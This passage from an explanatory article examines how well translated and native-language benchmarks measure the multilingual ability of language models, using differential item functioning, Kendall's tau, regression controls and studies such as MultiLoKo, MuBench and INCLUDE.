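Without Swahili, the Global MMLU average would be 24.3%. The percentages also leave out the anchors. If none of the 63 MGSM anchors has DIF, about 36% of all 250 items would have it, which is still a lot. The shifts are also large, changing the chance of a right answer across both tests by roughly 22 percentage points on average, and by 38 points for the flagged items.

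### Why does science have the most DIF?

Difficulty was more stable across languages in science and medicine, where the average correlation was 0.59, than in the other subjects, where it was 0.49. Dhar and colleagues suggest that translation affects reasoning and plain facts less than culturally specific knowledge. But science, technology and mathematics had the largest share of items with significant differential item functioning (DIF), at 45.1%, and the humanities had the smallest, at 23.5%.

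Both can be true because, when the items in a subject vary widely in difficulty, one can shift by a logit and a half without overtaking many others. The share of flagged items also depends on how precisely researchers can estimate each difficulty. For example, if half of 102 equally able models solve an item in each language, the standard error of the difference in difficulty is about 0.28 logits, so a shift of one logit is very unlikely to be chance. If 95% solve it, the standard error is about 0.64, and the same shift could easily be chance.

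The published averages fit this explanation. Business items shifted more than science items (1.84 logits against 1.66), but fewer of them had significant DIF. Global MMLU items also shifted more on average than MGSM items (1.50 logits against 1.14), but a smaller share had significant DIF (31.8% against 48.3%). These percentages therefore don't show that arithmetic suffers more in translation than general knowledge does.

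### How far can the results be trusted?

All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Many can probably barely read Swahili, and that alone can produce DIF in a multiple-choice test. Suppose a typical model has a 90% chance of answering one item correctly in English and a 30% chance on another, but guesses in Swahili and has a 25% chance on both. The first item is then 3.3 logits harder in Swahili and the second 0.3 logits harder. After subtracting the average shift of 1.8, the first item looks 1.5 logits too hard and the second 1.5 too easy, even if both translations are flawless. Some of the 69.1% in Swahili may come from this effect, because the one-parameter item response model does not account for guessing. A larger model that reads Swahili well might show far less DIF on the same items.

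The anchors are a second weakness. Dhar and colleagues chose items whose ranks looked stable, but they used the same answers to choose these anchors and to test for DIF. Some of the anchors will have looked stable by luck. Others may have kept their rank because nearly every model solved them in every language, which makes them little use for estimating how much harder the language is. If the anchors put the Swahili shift at 0.3 logits when it is really 0.8, every other item appears half a logit too hard. Choosing anchors with one half of the models and testing for DIF with the other half would remove that luck.

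Global MMLU seems to have had many such uninformative items. In most of the 42 combinations of language and subject, the half of the items that the one-parameter model selected ranked the language models in exactly the same order as the whole set did. The other half therefore added almost nothing to the ranking, presumably because nearly all the language models got those items right or nearly all got them wrong.

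The one-parameter model also assumes that every item has the same discrimination, although the study found that discrimination differs between items and between languages. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0 in both languages, but its discrimination is 2 in English and 0.5 in Swahili. A language model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of answering correctly in English and 62% in Swahili, while for one with an ability of −1 the chance rises from 12% to 38%. The item will appear harder in Swahili if most of the tested models are strong and easier if most are weak, so a test for DIF in difficulty can give opposite results with different sets of models. The significance tests may also produce too many false positives if many of the models are closely related.

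### What a flagged item doesn't explain

Dhar and colleagues attribute the shifts to translation and suggest retranslating or removing the flagged items. That is sensible for mistranslated items, but a flag doesn't show that the translation is at fault.

An item can have DIF even when its translation is perfect. If the answer to an MGSM problem is 2,000, the scoring program that reads "2.000" as 2 would mark many French answers wrong, so the problem would have DIF in French. A problem whose answer is 12 would not be affected. A law item that doesn't state a jurisdiction could have DIF because models assume a different country's law in each language. Models may also have memorised the English version of an item during training, which would make it unusually easy in English and only make it look hard in other languages.

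| Possible cause | A way to test it |
|---|---|
| Translation error | Bilingual experts repair the item, and the models answer the old and new versions |
| Missing context, such as the country | Add the same words to both versions |
| Memorised English item | Change the names and numbers in both versions |
| Misread answers | A person reads the models' complete answers |

An item about a fact that models learned from English text, but that rarely appeared in their Swahili text, would pass all four checks. As in exams for people, an item that reflects a real difference like this should usually stay in the test.

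### Changing the numbers

Templates like those in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* are one way to guard against memorised items, because a program can fill them in to generate any number of new problems and compute the answers. For the template "[name] bought [x] red apples and [y] green apples", for example, the answer is always x + y. Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian (2025) call this approach functional evaluation in *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They translated 100 arithmetic templates into French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Yoruba with Google Translate, and at least two native speakers of each language checked the translations. They then generated 50 problems from each template in each language, and six open models answered a random sample of 500 of these problems.

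Repeated variants help separate a slip from a real weakness. If a model solves 48 of 50 variants in Spanish and five of 50 in Yoruba, chance is not a plausible explanation. But 5,000 problems from 100 templates are not independent, because a mistranslated template can spoil all 50 of its variants. The native speakers checked the templates before the program filled them in, so they could have missed errors that appear only with particular numbers. In Arabic, for example, the form of a noun depends on the number before it.

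The new problems changed some comparisons. Among English, French and Spanish, the gap between Qwen3-8B's best and worst language was 14.4 points on MGSM but 8.6 on the new problems. Aya-23-35B generally beat Gemma 2 9B on MGSM but lost to it on the new problems. These changes may come partly from the different mix of problems, since the templates are not versions of the MGSM items.

Ojewale and colleagues also report that scores on their new problems fell by 24% in English, 17% in French and 18% in Spanish compared with MGSM. The English figure is hard to reconcile with their score ranges, because the lowest English score rose from 44% on MGSM to 49% on the new problems, and the highest rose from 86% to 87%. Their instruction-following test, in the same languages, showed much larger gaps between languages than the reading test Belebele, but the two tests measure different abilities.

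### Giving the same wrong answer

Questions that a model gets wrong in both languages are also informative. In *MuBench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure how often a model picks the same option in two languages, whether or not that option is correct. The benchmark covers 61 languages and 12 English tests, including MMLU. If an item fails the quality checks in one language, they remove it from all 61, so every comparison uses the same questions.

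Suppose a model gets the same 16 questions wrong in both English and Turkish. If it picks the same wrong option in both languages on 15 of them, it probably holds the same false belief in both, or the official answers are wrong. If it picks different options most of the time, it is more likely to be guessing. Han and colleagues found that a model's answers tend to agree most between languages in the same family, and almost perfectly for some pairs, such as Croatian and Serbian.

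Because a model that is usually right will also agree with itself more often, they divide the rate of agreement by the average accuracy in the two languages. This correction has an odd result. With four options, a model that guesses at random in both languages agrees with itself 25% of the time and is right 25% of the time:

0.25 / 0.25 = 1

A perfect model also scores 1. But a model that is right 80% of the time in each language, with errors that are independent across languages and spread evenly over the wrong options, gives the same answer in two languages about 65% of the time and scores only 0.82. The corrected figure can therefore make a guesser look more consistent than a good model. Subtracting the agreement expected by chance, as kappa does for human annotators, would avoid this.

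MuBench's accuracy scores are also hard to compare between models. GPT-4o translated the items and rated the translations before taking the test itself. On the MMLU part, it averaged 70.0%, only 2.3 points below its English score, while the open model Qwen2.5-72B averaged 36.3%, 7.6 points below its English score. These gaps don't show which model handles other languages better, because GPT-4o chose among labelled options, while the researchers scored Qwen by which completed sentence it gave the highest probability.

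Which wrong option models choose can also help explain DIF. If most models pick the wrong option C in Turkish but spread their errors over all the wrong options in English, something in the Turkish text is probably making C attractive. A bilingual reviewer can then start with the wording of that option instead of rereading the whole item.

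## Do translated exams agree with exams written in the language?

A translated exam can match its English source item by item and still predict poorly how models do on native exams. Even if a translator renders every MMLU question on American history perfectly into Turkish, the scores may not predict which models know Turkish history. Conversely, if translation errors lower every model's score by four points, the Turkish items are harder than the English ones, but the models that do best on them may still do best on native Turkish exams.

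Proxy validity is how well scores on a translated test predict scores on a native one. Researchers often check it by ranking the same models on both tests and calculating Kendall's tau. This counts the pairs of models that come in the same order on both tests (C) and the pairs that change order (D):

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A tau of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that half of the pairs change order.

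A high tau is weak evidence if the models differ greatly in strength. Suppose researchers test 29 models in four size classes, with seven, eight, seven and seven models. On both tests, every model beats all the models in smaller classes. Within a class, the translated test is no better than a coin toss at predicting the native order. Of the 406 pairs, 315 combine models from different classes and keep their order, while half of the other 91 change:

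τ = (360.5 − 45.5) / 406 ≈ 0.78

A developer choosing between two large models would learn nothing from this translated test, despite the high tau.

### Seven comparisons in Nordic and Baltic languages

The size classes in this example come from *Gold vs. Translation*, a study that tried to separate proxy validity from general strength. It tested 29 models in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. In each language, it compared scores on about 2,800 MMLU items translated by DeepL with scores on native tests. INCLUDE supplied exams in two of the languages, which made seven comparisons in all.

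| Native test | Content | Items | Culturally sensitive | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | University entrance exam and licensing exams for health professions | 545 | 14% | 0.89 |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | School exams, including Estonian as a second language | 1,614 | 45% | 0.88 |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | Local exams | 534 | 69% | 0.87 |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | Quizzes from the public broadcaster | 3,600 | 86% | 0.85 |
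| DanishCitizenTest | Citizenship and residence tests | 668 | 95% | 0.82 |
| INCLUDE (Estonian) | Local exams | 224 | 17% | 0.72 |
| SwedishFacts | Open questions about Swedish people and events | 1,292 | 98% | 0.51 |

GPT-5.2 supplied the cultural labels, and it matched the majority of human annotators on 90.6% of a sample.

The share of culturally sensitive items doesn't fully explain the order of the table. NRK-Quiz is largely about Norway but ranks the models much as translated MMLU does, perhaps because a model that has learned more facts about the world has usually learned more about Norway too. The Estonian part of INCLUDE has few sensitive items but agrees less well. It is also the smallest test, so chance will change the order of more models. A score of 60% on its 224 items has a standard error of 3.3 points, compared with 0.8 points on 3,600 items.

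Even with a tau of 0.89, it is uncertain which model is best. The top five models were the same on Skolprov and the Swedish MMLU, but only one model was in the top three of both, the smallest overlap possible with the same top five. The Lithuanian comparison had the same result. A Swedish hospital could use the translated exam to draw up a shortlist of models, but not to choose one from that shortlist.

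### What does the translated score add?

To allow for general strength, the researchers fitted two regressions for each native test:

Baseline: native score = a + b₁ × log(parameters) + b₂ × reading score

Extended: native score = a + b₁ × log(parameters) + b₂ × reading score + b₃ × translated score

The reading score is the model's result on the Belebele reading comprehension test in the same language. R² is the share of the variation in native scores that a regression explains. If R² barely rises in the extended regression, a developer could predict native scores about as well without the translated exam.

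| Native test | Baseline R² | Rise in R² | Share of the remainder explained | b₃ (95% interval) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | 0.856 | 0.128 | 89% | 1.06 (0.80 to 1.19) | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | 0.890 | 0.076 | 69% | 0.94 (0.67 to 1.13) | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz | 0.934 | 0.041 | 62% | 0.46 (0.29 to 0.59) | Robust |
| Exam-ET | 0.954 | 0.024 | 53% | 0.52 (0.34 to 0.85) | Robust |
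| INCLUDE (Estonian) | 0.818 | 0.059 | 32% | 0.84 (−0.02 to 1.30) | Marginal |
| DanishCitizenTest | 0.951 | 0.009 | 18% | 0.31 (0.01 to 0.57) | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 0.353 | 0.035 | 5% | 0.14 (−0.10 to 0.33) | Null |

Model size and reading ability explain 85.6% of the variation in Skolprov scores, and adding the score on the translated exam, the Swedish MMLU, raises this to 98.4%. If two models have the same size and reading score, and one scores ten points higher on the Swedish MMLU, the regression predicts that it will score about 10.6 points higher on Skolprov. The overlap in subjects probably contributes to this agreement. Of Skolprov's 545 items, 340 come from the licensing exams for health professions and 125 from a mathematics and physics test, and MMLU has questions in all these fields.

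The rise in R² can be misleading because it depends on how much variation the baseline leaves unexplained. The rise is smaller for Exam-ET than for SwedishFacts, but the baseline already explains 95.4% of the variation on Exam-ET. The translated score explains about half of the remaining variation on Exam-ET, compared with a twentieth on SwedishFacts.

The researchers called a result robust if it met three conditions:

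- The extended regression is a statistically significant improvement.
- The interval for b₃, from 5,000 random resamples of the 29 models, excludes zero.
- The coefficient b₃ stays positive and significant whichever of the 17 model families they leave out.

A result is marginal if it is significant with all the models but fails at least one of the other conditions. The Danish result is not significant without the Cohere, Llama or Qwen models, and the Estonian INCLUDE result is not significant without Qwen. On SwedishFacts, the improvement isn't significant even with all the models (p = 0.24), and the interval for b₃ includes zero.

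Even with these controls, the translated score may partly reflect a general ability to answer exam questions, because a newer model often beats an older one of the same size and strong models come close to the maximum on Belebele. So the researchers added each model's English MMLU score as a third control. Six of the seven comparisons remained significant, and the Danish coefficient rose from 0.31 to 0.57. The translated exam therefore has some predictive value beyond that of the English score.

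### Why is SwedishFacts different?

SwedishFacts has the largest share of culturally sensitive items and is the only one of the seven tests in which the model has to write its own answer. The null result could therefore mean that translated MMLU predicts local knowledge poorly, or that a multiple-choice exam predicts open-ended answers poorly.

The Danish citizenship questions are some evidence that local content matters. They are nearly as local as SwedishFacts but are multiple-choice, and the translated score also adds little for them. Across the other six comparisons, the rise in R² tends to shrink as the share of sensitive items grows, and SwedishFacts lies near that trend line, but the trend isn't statistically significant.

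The format of SwedishFacts may also affect its scores. Size and reading ability explain only 35% of the variation on SwedishFacts, compared with at least 82% on every other test. Scores on open-ended questions can differ between models for reasons unrelated to knowledge. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) gave 11 models short factual questions without answer options. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.8% on the English questions because the scoring program couldn't parse its answers. Across languages, the base version of Qwen2.5 72B, which wasn't trained as a chat assistant, scored 19.7%, while the chat version scored 2.5%. If some models had similar trouble on SwedishFacts, their scores would partly measure how they phrase answers.

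Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding answer options to the SwedishFacts questions, or by removing the options from Skolprov items that make sense without them.

### Local questions in 31 languages

MultiLoKo's comparison of local and translated questions avoids this problem, because both kinds are open-ended. For each of 31 languages, Hupkes and Bogoychev started from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages. Annotators discarded topics known around the world, such as YouTube, and native speakers wrote 500 questions per language about the rest. Other annotators reviewed the questions, and two more people answered them. Hupkes and Bogoychev dropped a question if either of those two people thought its official answer was wrong. Translators then put the English questions into the other 30 languages, and the questions written in those languages into English.

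GPT-4o scored 22 points lower on the local questions than on the translated ones in one language and 14 points higher in another. These differences largely cancelled out across languages, averaging 0.35 points. All 11 models ranked in the same order on both sets of questions.

Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that translated questions may be good enough for comparing models on average, but not for deciding which languages to improve. The evidence for the second conclusion is stronger. When they ranked the languages by Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores, the local and translated questions gave orders that correlated at only 0.54. Both sets of questions ranked the 11 models in the same order, but this was partly luck, because the three best models were within half a point of one another. The models' average scores on the local questions also ranged from 2.5% to 34.4%, which made much of the order easy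 to reproduce.

The researchers repeated the comparison with Google's translations instead of human ones. Every model's average score fell, by 0.4 to 5.8 points, but the ranking hardly changed.

### Do native tests agree better with people's votes?

Researchers have also compared both kinds of exam with users' preferences, since the exams are meant to indicate how useful a model is. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,024 papers with non-English or multilingual tests from 2021 to 2024. In 61.4% of them the material was originally in the language of the test, and 13.2% used human translation. Most of these tests weren't exams. The most common task was classifying texts, and the most common sources were news and social media. The figures are therefore compatible with Hupkes and Bogoychev's claim that the multilingual tests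 people often use for language models are virtually all translations from English.

Wu and colleagues then ranked 30 models on several tests and compared the rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on models' answers. The table shows some of the rank correlations for Chinese.

| Test in Chinese | Origin | Correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM (arithmetic) | Translated | 0.86 |
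| ARC (school science) | Translated | 0.82 |
| CMMLU (exams from China) | Native | 0.68 |
| Global MMLU | Translated | 0.49 |
| MMLU | Translated | 0.47 |
| XQuAD (questions about a text) | Translated | 0.11 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that localised tests agree better with human judgements, based on the gap between CMMLU and the two versions of MMLU. Their evidence is one native test in one language. With 30 models, a correlation of 0.68 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.85, which includes 0.49. Two translated tests also agreed with human judgements better than the native one did, so the subject of a test seems to matter at least as much as where its questions were written.

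Votes are also an odd standard for a knowledge exam. Wu and colleagues had a model sort 10,000 user requests in each of six languages, and it classified 30% to 45% of them as writing tasks. A user who wants a letter in good Chinese will vote for the better letter, which may not come from the model that knows more Chinese law.

### Do the popular tests measure language ability?

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, argue that popular multilingual tests mostly measure reasoning and recall, whether the questions are translated or native. They tested Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each in one variant that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't. They compared how the six variants ranked on each multilingual test with how they ranked on an English test of a similar skill and in votes on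 LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena).

| Test | Correlation with a similar English test | Correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|
| MT-AIME24 (translated competition mathematics) | 0.94 | −0.09 |
| INCLUDE (native exams) | 0.83 | −0.26 |
| Round-trip translation | – | 0.94 |

Round-trip translation uses back-translation to test the model instead of the exam. A second model compares the original English passage with the back-translated version to find differences in meaning.

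The researchers also sorted the errors that Qwen3-235B's reasoning variant made in 11 languages. In French, Russian and Thai, all its mistakes on the mathematics problems were failures of reasoning, not misreadings of the question. In Bengali and Chinese, over 96% of its mistakes on INCLUDE were wrong or missing facts. Models nearly always reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question.

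The correlations with votes are very uncertain because they come from only six variants of three models. At 0.94, the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent variants. The −0.26 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.7. Skorobogat and colleagues say that these figures indicate a direction and aren't tests in their own right.

Skorobogat and colleagues' result for translated mathematics looks like the opposite of Wu and colleagues' 0.86 for MGSM. One likely reason is the choice of models. Wu and colleagues compared 30 models of very different strength, and stronger models tend to do better both on exams and in votes. Skorobogat and colleagues chose models of similar strength, which removes most of that effect. The remaining differences are largely between reasoning and ordinary variants, and long reasoning helps much more with competition mathematics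 than with the requests people vote on.

The error analysis is better evidence, at least for strong models in languages they know well, but it doesn't mean the exams are invalid. An exam for Korean pharmacists should separate models by what they know about pharmacy. The finding is a problem for developers who present higher scores on such exams as progress in Korean.

A model that seems not to know a fact may still answer correctly when asked in another language. MultiLoKo has the same local questions in the original language and in English. Of the questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash solved in at least one of the two, it solved only 46% in both.

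Misreadings could be much more common in languages that models handle badly. The same paper includes a round-trip test in which a model translates passages through four languages in a row, such as Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and then back into English. The results from Qwen3-235B's reasoning variant were acceptable for 80% of passages on the three chains of well-resourced languages, but for 1.2% on the African and South American chains.

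### Translation quality as a predictor

Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, found that translation quality predicts scores on many of the same popular tests. They had 14 models translate English sentences into many languages, scored the translations automatically and compared the results with nine multilingual tests. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the median correlation was 0.91 with the translation measure that worked best. This seems to contradict the claim that such tests have little to do with language ability, but the two studies make different comparisons. Skorobogat and colleagues compare models with one another, whereas Issaka and colleagues compare languages within one model. Suppose two models get these scores:

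| | Translation, Spanish | Translation, Yoruba | Exam, Spanish | Exam, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| Model B | 85 | 45 | 85 | 55 |

Each model does better on the exam in the language it translates better, so translation quality predicts which language a model will be weaker in. But model A translates better while model B scores higher on the exams, so choosing a model for an exam by its translation quality would lead to the wrong choice.

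Issaka and colleagues' method is therefore useful for finding a model's weak languages with few resources, which is how they recommend using it. It can't show that a higher exam score means better language skills, because more training text in a language could raise both results.

Some of the correlations are also less independent than they look. The correlation of 0.94 between translation and reading comprehension covers 115 languages, but the reading comprehension test, Belebele, takes its passages from FLORES-200, which also supplied the sentences for translation. HellaSwag, with a correlation of 0.97, was machine-translated, so its questions may be worse in languages that are hard to translate into. Some other correlations rest on only three languages.

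INCLUDE had the weakest median correlation for Phi-4, at 0.62. Issaka and colleagues suggest that some tests need specialised skills that translation doesn't capture. INCLUDE also has different questions in every language. If the Greek exams are harder than the Polish ones, a model will score lower in Greek even if it is equally good at both languages.

### Problems with native exams as a standard

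All the comparisons with native exams treat the native score as correct, but native exams have faults too. INCLUDE, whose construction is well documented, is one example. Romanou and colleagues used software to extract questions from 1,926 exams, and native speakers corrected mistakes by checking the questions against the original documents. These questions make up 60.2% of the collection, and the rest came from tests that other researchers had already published. For the standard version, the team selected up to 550 questions per language, 500 of them from fields linked to regional knowledge. They left out questions with fewer than four options and cut those with more down to four, which makes some questions easier than they were for the original candidates.

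Exams written in the language are also subject to method bias, because the testing procedure can affect scores. With five solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 77.3% on INCLUDE and Llama 3.1 70B scored 70.6%. When the prompt instead gave no examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o rose to 79.0% and Llama fell to 60.6%. The gap between them grew from about 7 points to about 18.

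**Training data.** Models may well have seen at least some of INCLUDE's questions in training, although Skorobogat and colleagues list it as free of contamination. INCLUDE reuses published collections, including EXAMS, a set of European school exams that Meta used to train Llama 3, according to Hupkes and Bogoychev. Contamination can affect translated exams too, since Wu and colleagues cite evidence that a model which has memorised a test in one language can do better on it in another. MultiLoKo keeps half of its questions unpublished, but the Wikipedia pages behind them are public.

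**Errors.** Checking a question against the original document finds extraction mistakes, but not official answers that were always wrong or are now out of date. In the Nordic and Baltic study, GPT-5.2 marked 1,023 of the 3,600 Norwegian quiz questions as time-sensitive because they contain dates or words such as "currently". Some of their official answers may no longer be correct.

A German driving test and a French history exam aren't calibrated to the same difficulty, so 70% on one can't be compared with 60% on the other. MultiLoKo's writers all followed the same instructions, but their questions still seem to differ in difficulty. Models did better in Tagalog than in every other language but one, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog questions are easier.

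Translating the native questions into English and comparing the languages again helps show whether low scores come from hard questions or from a model's weakness in the language. In MultiLoKo, Bengali rose from 26th place to fourth when the models got the questions in English, and Hindi rose from 14th to fifth. Weak Bengali is therefore a better explanation of the low Bengali scores than hard questions. This check is imperfect because translating questions into English can also make them harder. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored six points higher on average when the questions were in the original language.
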